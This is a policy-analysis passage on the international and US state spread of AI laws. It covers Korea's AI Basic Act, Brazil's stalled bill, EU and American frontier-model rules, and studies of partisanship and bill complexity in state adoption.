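South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on January 22, 2026, according to CoinGeek's *South Korea AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026). Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes it as following the example of the EU's and Colorado's laws. The act puts duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as energy and transportation, requires labels on AI-generated content, and sets safety requirements for the most capable models.

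South Korea's labeling rules largely match the EU's but apply more narrowly, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Its fines are far smaller than the EU's, at most 30 million won (about $20,300), and apply only if a company ignores an order to correct a violation. When the law took effect, the government believed that no service in the country counted as high-impact and that no model anywhere met the criteria for the safety duties. To fall under those duties, a model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and be able to affect fundamental rights broadly, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

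Korean officials openly discussed complexity and timing. Companies had complained that the definition of high-impact AI was ambiguous, and the science ministry responded by promising "minimal regulation" and a help desk (KBS World's *ICT Ministry Pledges to Implement AI Framework Act*). The ministry also said it would generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year. Deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man said the law had passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going". These reasons did not depend on results from Europe, where the equivalent high-risk duties had not begun.

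Factors other than complexity had also held up earlier attempts. Korea's first AI bill, from 2020, stalled partly because critics thought it put industry's interests ahead of protecting citizens, according to the International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader*.

Korea's grace period is much closer to a trial than the EU's delay. Korean companies already have to work out whether the law covers them, while European companies can wait. Korean officials can therefore learn from companies' questions and mistakes. But because the ministry is hardly enforcing the law, nobody finds out how well it works when companies resist it.

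Between June 22 and August 3, 2026, legislators introduced nine bills to amend the law, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would drop the labeling requirement for minor edits such as color correction. Another would let the state designate models that threaten national security. A third would classify software that assigns work to employees as high-impact, which would bring Korea's list closer to the EU's. A parliamentary official said the bills reflected problems in running the system, although the security bill also responds to more capable models, which might have worried legislators anyway.

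One set of amendments had already taken effect on July 21. It requires public bodies to consider AI products first when they buy, and the state to support people who struggle to use AI. Industry was still unhappy with the criteria for high-impact AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

### Brazil's stalled bill

In 2024, Brazil's Senate passed a bill, PL 2338, that is much closer to the EU's law. It puts heavier duties on riskier systems, including impact assessments for some high-risk ones, according to Exame's *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial (PL 2338)* (2026). The Chamber of Deputies has had the bill since early 2025.

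In May 2026, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the Chamber's text, said he would remove the bill's risk classification and leave it to regulators (Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*). He argued that a technology may be high-risk when it is new but not after people have tested and controlled it. He was objecting more to fixing the list in a statute than to complexity. Removing the classification would shorten the law, but companies would still have to learn which systems counted as high-risk, and until regulators decided, they would know less than under the Senate's version.

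Chamber president Hugo Motta expected Ribeiro to present his text on June 9 (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). That day, Motta postponed the vote until the Chamber could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). *Projetos sobre IA ganham força no Congresso* (Diário do Nordeste) attributes the long delay to deputies' disagreements with parts of the Senate's text.

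Narrower bills have meanwhile appeared, as they did in US states. In June, a Chamber committee approved a bill on consumers' rights that includes audits for discrimination and human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). Another bill, PL 762, concentrates on sectors where mistakes can cause people to lose their lives, rights or essential services. It was still competing with the Senate's bill at the end of August, according to *REGULAR A INTELIGÊNCIA ARTIFICIAL SEM SUFOCAR O FUTURO* (Diniz and Garcia Redondo, 2026), an opinion article that warns against a "wall of bureaucracy".

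### Japan, Canada and Vietnam

Japan rejected most of the EU's approach. Its 2025 AI Promotion Act relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). The government says it wants to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. This is an argument about relative advantage, with industrial growth as the benefit. The Act has little need for a phased start because it gives companies few duties to prepare for.

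Canada's government proposed its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its law. The bill would have put the main duties on "high-impact" systems but left officials to define that term later, much as Ribeiro now suggests for Brazil. Critics found this too vague, and the responsible minister proposed adding a list of uses such as employment and health care. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended early. Parliament never voted it down, so there is no official reason for its failure, but a simpler bill might have passed in the two and a half years available.

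Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. Like the EU's act, it sorts systems by risk. Most existing systems have a year to comply, while those in health, education and finance have 18 months. By contrast, many existing systems in the EU may never have to comply with the EU's act.

Phased starts are common among these laws, and Korean officials cited the burden on companies as a reason for theirs. Visible results from the AI Act had little influence, since most of these governments wrote their bills before its main duties applied.

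### Did other governments react to the EU's delay?

The evidence that other countries reacted to the EU's proposed delay is circumstantial. In January 2026, two months after the Commission proposed it, Korean officials said they might extend their grace period depending on how international standards and market conditions developed. They may have had Europe in mind, but The Korea Herald does not link their statement to the EU's delay. The EU's timetable left Korean companies exposed, and Lim Jung-wook of Startup Alliance, a Korean industry group, asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?" in The News International's *South Korea passes world’s first comprehensive AI law, reshaping global regulation*.

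Ribeiro announced his change to Brazil's bill in the same month that EU negotiators agreed on the new dates, and he had traveled abroad to study other countries' rules. But his stated reason was changing technology, and Motta's concerned the Senate. Colorado also replaced its high-risk law that month, after two years of local objections and a lawsuit, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the EU influenced Brazil.

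Committee reports or speeches that cite the EU's delay would be better evidence. Researchers could also check whether governments that had modeled their bills on the AI Act postponed them more often after November 2025 than governments with unrelated bills did.

### Frontier rules in Europe and America

The EU's duties for general-purpose models started on schedule in August 2025. Developers of the largest models must evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice describes in detail how companies can meet them.

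*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the code's safety chapter with six state bills on frontier models, the companies' commitments at the Seoul summit, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for developers to adopt a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them.

The EU's strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold, and officials can add smaller models they consider dangerous. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 between the two thresholds, so the EU's threshold covered roughly six times as many models as the American one.

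The code also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Its deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health or property. It requires outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified expert.

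But California's vetoed SB 1047 was stricter than Europe's rules in at least one respect, because it would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS reports that European legislators never considered such a rule. Caroli worked on the CSIS report, so it draws on her inside knowledge of the negotiations but is not independent of them.

CSIS doubts that the similarities come from a Brussels effect and calls the process "coevolution". Biden's order came before the final AI Act and gave European negotiators a benchmark for their computing threshold. Some people worked on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead another and co-wrote the report that Governor Newsom commissioned. Mostly the same companies commented on all the proposals.

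The content of the rules also suggests that California and the EU both drew on company practice. Their rules are most similar on what developers were already doing, and developers had begun publishing safety frameworks almost two years before the EU's duties applied. The rules differ most on what legislators had to define for themselves, such as thresholds and categories of risk. If California had copied the EU, it would probably have adopted some of the EU's definitions.

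Diffusion can occur even when two rules share a source. Developers that had to prepare safety documents for Europe had less reason to fight a similar duty in California. If that made SB 53 more likely to pass, the EU's adoption influenced California's even if California copied no text. Researchers could test this by checking whether companies that signed the code lobbied less against state frontier AI bills than companies that didn't. A difference could have another explanation, though, because companies that dislike regulation may both refuse to sign and lobby harder.

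### Same name, different contents

Two studies from 2026 show how much government documents with the same name can differ. For *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) searched 205 countries and found that 95 had published a national AI strategy. They excluded documents that were unavailable or not in English and read 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They recorded which goals, ways of reaching them, and principles each one mentioned.

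| Element | National strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Nearly every government promised ethical AI, but most said much less about how they would achieve it. Fewer than 30 strategies emphasized laws and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. These counts may overstate how much governments agree, because a strategy with one sentence on ethics counts the same as one with a full chapter.

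National strategies matched the regional strategy most closely in Africa, even though the African Union can't force its members to follow it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity used the regional strategy as a template. However, the comparison can't establish who influenced whom. The study treats a 2025 action plan as the EU's current strategy, but many member states had published their own strategies years earlier, so they could not have copied it.

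Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries from public registers of the AI systems that governments use. They checked which of 23 kinds of information each register had a field for. Every register gave a system's name and the organization responsible for it. Only the Dutch and US registers had a field for risks, and only the US register had one for how people could appeal.

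The similarity of two registers is the number of fields that both have divided by the number that at least one has, so a score of 1 means identical fields. Across 120 pairs, scores averaged 0.53 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.85. Pairs launched within two years of each other averaged 0.540 and other pairs 0.504, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If governments had been copying the latest model, registers launched around the same time should have been more alike.

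The score also depends on how many fields each register has. Argentina's register has five of the fields and the American one has 21, so their similarity could not exceed 5/21, or about 0.24, even if Argentina had copied every field from the US. Longer registers were not necessarily more informative. American agencies filled in 55% of the fields on average, while all of Argentina's were filled in.

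Counting the countries with an AI strategy or register therefore greatly overstates how much they agree. US states also change rules as they adopt them, but no two of the countries' registers are nearly as similar as the frontier AI laws of New York and California.

### Findings from US states that may not apply

Adopters are harder to count when rules spread between countries. The AI Act became law in all 27 EU member states through one decision. A study that counted them as 27 separate adopters would find a sharp rise in the adoption hazard in 2024 and would attribute that rise to the act's features, including its complexity.

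The research on model laws may also apply poorly to diffusion between countries, because American legislators all received the same finished English text and work within similar legal systems. A Brazilian or Vietnamese drafter has to translate a foreign law and fit it to different courts, agencies and rights. Copying therefore saves less work, especially on a complex law, so complexity could slow diffusion more between countries than between American states.

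Trade, however, could lead a government to accept a complicated law that it wouldn't have written itself. Siegmann and Anderljung expected countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy its high-risk requirements, since incompatible rules would make trade harder. US states have less reason to copy each other's laws for the sake of trade, because they already share a single market and can't negotiate trade agreements with each other.

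Capacity also differs more between countries. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that some governments can test AI systems on their own computers, while others depend on imported hardware and foreign cloud companies. A small country might quickly copy a rule on evaluating models but have nobody who can check the evaluations. Adoption alone doesn't show that a rule is being used. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 law on defective products, according to Siegmann and Anderljung, although it had led to little litigation even in Europe.

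Governments may also find it harder to learn from foreign results. American states can often compare themselves using national statistics, but countries often lack even a reliable list of the AI systems in use. Das and Guha compared the 1,507 records in the Netherlands' own register with 168 Dutch records in a European database and could match only nine.

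## How much of the spread is due to politics rather than to the rule?

California, New York and Illinois all had a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers when they enacted frontier disclosure duties. Texas, under Republican control, passed a law that mainly bans a few harmful uses of AI. If party explains this difference, the next states to adopt a frontier law will probably be Democratic, and simplifying the bill may do little to persuade the others.

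### Party control and 602 state laws

The best evidence on how much party matters comes from DellaVigna and Kim's *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025), a study of 602 laws that spread among the 48 contiguous states between the 1950s and 2020. They took 549 of the laws from the State Policy Innovation and Diffusion database and 53 from economics papers on the effects of state laws. They asked whether a state is more likely to adopt a law once similar states have it, and which kind of similarity matters most.

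For each state that lacked a law in a given year, they picked the closest third of the other states, measured by location, by population and economy, or by voting. For party control, they used the states whose governments had the same partisan makeup. They then compared the number of adopters in each group with the number expected by chance. If 16 states have a law and five of them are among a state's 15 nearest, that is about the number expected by chance, so the measure is close to 0. If ten of them are among the 15 nearest, the measure is close to 1.

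The table converts their coefficients into the factor by which the odds of adoption rise when a measure goes from 0 to 1.

| Adoption by states with a similar | 1970s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| Population and economy | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Republican vote share | 1.11 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.62 |
| Party in full control of the government | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.90 |

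In the 2010s, a state had about a 5% chance of adopting a given law in a given year. Multiplying the odds by 1.90 raises that chance to about 9%. The last row applies only to states where one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. States with divided governments did not follow one another.

States under the same party might adopt the same laws simply because their voters want the same things. To check, DellaVigna and Kim added survey data on voters' opinions and figures on migration between states. The coefficient for vote share in the most recent decades fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the one for party control fell only from 0.58 to 0.55. They conclude that the parties themselves are probably driving the change. They also found that after one party gained full control of a state between 1990 and 2020, the state's yearly chance of adopting laws that suited that party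 rose by about 2 percentage points relative to laws that suited the other. They found no such effect between 1950 and 1989.

None of this proves that governments copy others run by their own party. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy*, a field experiment, points out that governments of the same party often face similar problems and may try the same solution independently. Volden's *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* likewise showed that much of the accepted evidence of diffusion could have come from governments that learned only from their own experience.

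Laws now spread faster, but not necessarily further. Of the laws introduced since 2000, 37% had reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years, compared with 22% of those from the 1980s and 1990s. The share that reached more than 20 states did not change significantly. A frontier law could therefore spread quickly among Democratic states and then stop, and its first few years would look the same as the start of a national trend.

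We can't tell from the study whether party matters more than a law's features, because the model gives each law its own baseline rate of adoption in each decade. If complex laws spread at half the speed of simple ones, the baselines would absorb the whole difference. The results therefore help predict which states will adopt a law, but they don't explain why one law ends up with 40 adopters and another with five.

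DellaVigna and Kim did not have the texts of the laws, so they could not score their complexity. The closest they came to measuring a feature of the laws was sorting those studied in economics papers into effective and ineffective ones. Party had become important to the adoption of both groups, so evidence that a law works has not been enough to keep party from influencing whether it is adopted.

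### How legislators vote on AI bills

Early AI bills were less partisan than most bills. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 181 state bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt an AI law, but this result passed only a lenient statistical test. High unemployment and inflation were more consistent predictors, and both made adoption less likely. Adoption by neighboring or ideologically similar states made no significant difference.

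The adoption model treats all AI laws alike, so a law creating a study commission counts as much as one banning discriminatory software. Votes by individual legislators are more informative. Parinandi and colleagues collected more than 1,700 votes from 32 final roll calls and separated consumer protection bills from the rest, most of which promote the AI industry. The estimated chance of voting for a consumer protection bill was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a Republican. The parties did not clearly differ on the other bills.

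The effect of party depends partly on what a bill does. But the researchers classified bills by purpose, not by complexity or any of Rogers' other attributes. Consumer protection bills probably also create more work for businesses, and with only 32 roll calls it would be hard to tell whether Republicans objected to the purpose or to the burden. The sample also leaves out every bill that died before a final vote.

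*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey from late 2021 and early 2022, when the parties already disagreed about how to regulate AI. Of the 129 state legislative offices that responded, 65% said it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, and none were from California or Texas.

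### Which bills pass

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 bills introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Legislators introduced many AI bills in Democratic-leaning states with young populations and in high-income states with Democratic governors. California, New York and Illinois belong to both groups. A Republican-leaning electorate was enough to put a state in the group with few bills.

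The sample is far from complete. The Cato Institute's *States Remain AI Regulatory Leader* reports that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 alone. The number of bills introduced is also a poor indicator of which laws a state ends up with. Utah and Texas both have prominent AI laws despite their Republican electorates.

In a follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) compared success rates by subject. Legislatures had passed 38.6% of bills on responsible governance (44 of 114), but only 15.5% of those on transparency and an even smaller share of those protecting individuals. The researchers suspect that governance bills do well because few people object to them on ideological grounds.

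They also found that more AI bills failed in states with highly educated populations, and suggest that legislators there write more ambitious and complex bills. They did not measure complexity, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, a study that includes education but leaves out complexity will attribute some of the effect of complexity to the state.

In *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, a 2025 Georgia Tech dissertation, Eunji Emily Kim analyzed the full text of more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were significantly more likely to pass if their sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Bills with more co-sponsors also did better, while bills in more educated states were less likely to pass. Kim found only limited reuse of text between states across sessions. Much of the similar wording came from legislators reintroducing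 bills in their own state.

Politics may matter more at some stages of a bill's passage than at others. Khan, Akengin and colleagues, in *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, studied 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026 and modeled two stages separately. They found that referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, while alignment across party lines was decisive for enactment. Referral may depend partly on the bill itself, since leaders are more likely to send technical bills to specialists.

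The main findings of these studies concern parties, sponsors, states and subjects. None is an estimate of how a bill's complexity, trialability or observability affects its chances. The studies show that politics matters for AI bills, but not how much would be left to explain once researchers had measured these features of the bills.

The model bills that legislators copied give some further evidence of party networks. Every bill that closely matched the model from ALEC, a conservative group, came from a state with a Republican legislature, and every state bill that matched the Lawyers' Committee's model came from a state with a Democratic one. Workday's model appeared in both kinds of state, perhaps because a company that sells software everywhere has reason to approach both parties.

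### Evidence that persuades opponents

Officials sometimes take an interest in policies that don't suit their ideology. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) described other communities' left-leaning interventions on commercial zoning and home foreclosures to local officials across the US and asked whether they wanted to learn more. As expected, conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones.

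The researchers then varied whether officials read that the policy had succeeded or failed, and whether they read that Republicans or Democrats had adopted it. When the description said either that the policy had succeeded or that Republicans had adopted it, about two-thirds of conservatives wanted to learn more. That made them as interested as liberals were without that information.

Wanting to read about a policy is a much smaller step than voting for it, and zoning doesn't attract national campaigns. But the experiment suggests that observability can reduce the effect of party. A conservative legislator who could see that California's SB 53 had prevented accidents might disregard where the law came from. Nobody can show that yet, so which party controls the states that adopted it is one of the few things the legislator can easily learn about the law.

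Adoption by a Republican state might therefore do more to spread frontier AI laws than adoption by another Democratic one. If a state like Utah passed a version of SB 53, conservative legislators elsewhere would have an example from their own party, even if the text were no simpler and there were still no results to cite.

### Pressure from Washington

Federal preemption could stop a rule from spreading whatever its features. In Shipan and Volden's study of smoking rules, a state law that barred local rules cut the odds that a city would adopt one by 94%, which is far larger than any estimated effect of a rule's complexity. A reduction of that size would turn a 5% yearly chance of adoption into about 0.3%.

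In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, as Denford and colleagues recount. On December 11, President Trump issued an executive order that directs the attorney general to challenge state laws the administration thinks impede American leadership in AI. It also threatens to withhold federal infrastructure money from states that don't comply. The order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on judges and on how much states fear losing the money.

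Colorado replaced its first AI law a month after the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law. Businesses had already opposed the law for two years, so the lawsuit may only have sped up the change.

The administration has pointed to the number of state AI bills as a reason for a national policy. In *Patchwork or Consensus*, the Institute for Family Studies (2026) responds that states enacted only 136 of 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, and that just 26 of these directly regulated AI companies. It also argues that the laws passed since 2023 reflect a growing consensus that could become a template for federal rules.

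Any single preemption bill is unlikely to pass Congress. *From Proposals to Enactment* found that only 4.23% of AI bills in Congress reached any final outcome. But leaders can attach preemption to a larger bill that Congress has to pass, so this rate may understate the risk of preemption.

The threat of preemption could also speed adoption. Suppose a state wants to wait two years to see how California's law works, and there is a 30% chance each year that Congress will ban new state laws but leave existing ones in place. The chance that the state can still act after two years is 0.7², or 49%. A legislature that wants a law would have a strong reason to pass it immediately. It would not have this reason if Congress would cancel existing laws too, although states might still hurry to give Congress a model to copy.

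New York and Illinois provide little evidence either way. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, but the legislature had passed it six months earlier. Illinois passed its law five months after the order, but by then it had OpenAI's support and two similar laws to copy.

Federal pressure may also change the form a rule takes. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) includes interviews with members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. One noted that a state law would have to survive legal challenges, including federal ones. Another expected little action from the legislature and said this had helped make the case for an executive order and a council. Two AI bills with enforcement provisions remain in committee. A study that counts only statutes would classify North Carolina as inactive, although its governor and agencies may be doing some of what a statute would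 do.

The order's effect also depends partly on a rule's features. The administration says the order is aimed at burdensome laws, so a law that requires yearly assessments is a more likely target than one that creates a study commission. States may therefore choose lighter rules to avoid a lawsuit, and those rules would then appear to spread because they were simple.

Campaign groups could also influence adoption. If an industry group helped defeat the sponsor of a frontier AI bill, legislators in other states might drop similar bills without reading them. If the sponsor won despite the spending, or with a safety group's help, they might conclude that the issue was politically safe. To separate the effect of campaign spending from the effect of the bill itself, researchers would need to compare states that considered similar texts but had very different amounts of spending.

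### The case that attributes are secondary

The history of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, is good evidence that politics can matter more than a policy's design. States could join from 1966, with the federal government paying 50% to 83% of the cost. Twenty-six did so within a year and nearly all within four, and DellaVigna and Kim found that a state's politics did not predict how soon it joined. In 2014, states could expand the program to more people on even better terms, with the federal government paying the full cost at first and 90% later. This time, the Republican share of the vote predicted very accurately when, if ever, a state would expand it.

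Republican states had more residents who stood to benefit from the expansion, so need can't explain why they held back. Complexity probably can't either, since expanding an existing program is unlikely to have been much more complex than creating one. The two policies were not identical, but their financing was similar, and they differed far less than the politics around them did.

Public health rules show the same change. Party control had no effect on the adoption of 28 state vaccination policies that began to spread from 1980 onward, but it strongly predicted the adoption of 76 COVID-19 policies, such as mask rules and school closures. Here, though, the rules also differed, since closing schools disrupts many more lives than requiring vaccinations in hospitals.

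The estimated effect of politics is also larger than that of a rule's complexity. In the 2010s, adoption by states under the same party raised a state's yearly chance of adopting a policy from about 5% to 9%. Mallinson estimated that complexity lowered the chance from 10% to about 8%, but that estimate is uncertain. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the first contrasts two very different patterns of adoption and the second relies on a crude measure of complexity.

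However, even if party strongly affects which states adopt a rule, the rule's attributes can still strongly affect how many do. Suppose there are 25 Democratic and 25 Republican states. Each year, a state that has not yet adopted a complex rule has a 10% chance of doing so if it is Democratic and a 2% chance if it is Republican. A simpler version doubles both chances. After five years, about 13 states would have the complex rule, compared with 21 for the simple one. Party would be by far the best predictor of which states had adopted either version, but simplifying the rule would still have added about eight adopters.

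A law's features also matter when the law is of a kind that rarely divides the parties. The Uniform Law Commission concentrates on nonpartisan legislation, and states were less likely to adopt its more complex model laws. Complexity may matter mainly for laws like these, and most legislators may decide how to vote on a partisan bill before they get to the details.

### Features chosen to win votes

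The harder problem is that sponsors choose a bill's features with the politics in mind. Jacobson and colleagues studied the debates over AI rules in three states and found that sponsors changed both what their bills required and how they described the bills.

| Rule | Main duty | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that assesses defendants before trial | Open the software's documents to the public | Unanimous support |
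| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video interviews | Tell applicants and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: amendment to the 2019 law | Report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Test for discrimination and report the results | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Republicans divided |

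Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents doubted that racial bias was a real problem and questioned whether anyone could carry out the checks. After the bill narrowly passed a committee, its Republican sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, agreed to focus on transparency and removed the requirement. This made the bill easier to comply with and avoided an argument about race, so we can't tell from the unanimous vote which of the two mattered.

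In Illinois, a Republican legislator who supported the 2019 bill stressed that it only required employers to inform applicants. Two years later, an amendment added a reporting duty with no means of enforcement, and some Republicans voted against it. The heavier burden may have reduced support, but the new duty also concerned race, which may have been the reason for their opposition.

The stronger of Colorado's two laws won more Republican support. The 2022 law paused the buying of facial recognition systems, while the 2021 law imposed a duty to test and report. Insurers had opposed the 2021 bill as a group, but police representatives disagreed with one another about the 2022 bill, and six academics supported its restrictions. The 2022 sponsors had also combined policing with schools, which kept the debate from turning into the usual one about crime.

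Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", meaning that advocates attach a new issue to whichever policy field offers the easiest politics. This is easier with a new technology, because legislators have not yet settled whether AI is a question of privacy, policing, jobs or civil rights. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so they can't say how often such changes fail to save a bill.

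When sponsors behave this way, comparing the pass rates of simple and complex bills can give the wrong answer. Suppose legislatures friendly to AI regulation pass 60% of complex bills and 80% of simple ones, while hostile legislatures pass 10% and 30%. Simplicity adds 20 percentage points in both. But if sponsors introduce only complex bills in friendly legislatures and only simple ones in hostile legislatures, complex bills will pass 60% of the time and simple ones 30%, so complexity will seem to double a bill's chances. Controlling for party won't help, because each kind of legislature considered only one kind of bill.

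The frontier laws have the same problem. California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 53 shortly before it passed, and New York's legislators rewrote the RAISE Act to satisfy their governor. The lighter duties may have helped both laws pass, but legislators lightened them partly to win over people whose approval they needed.
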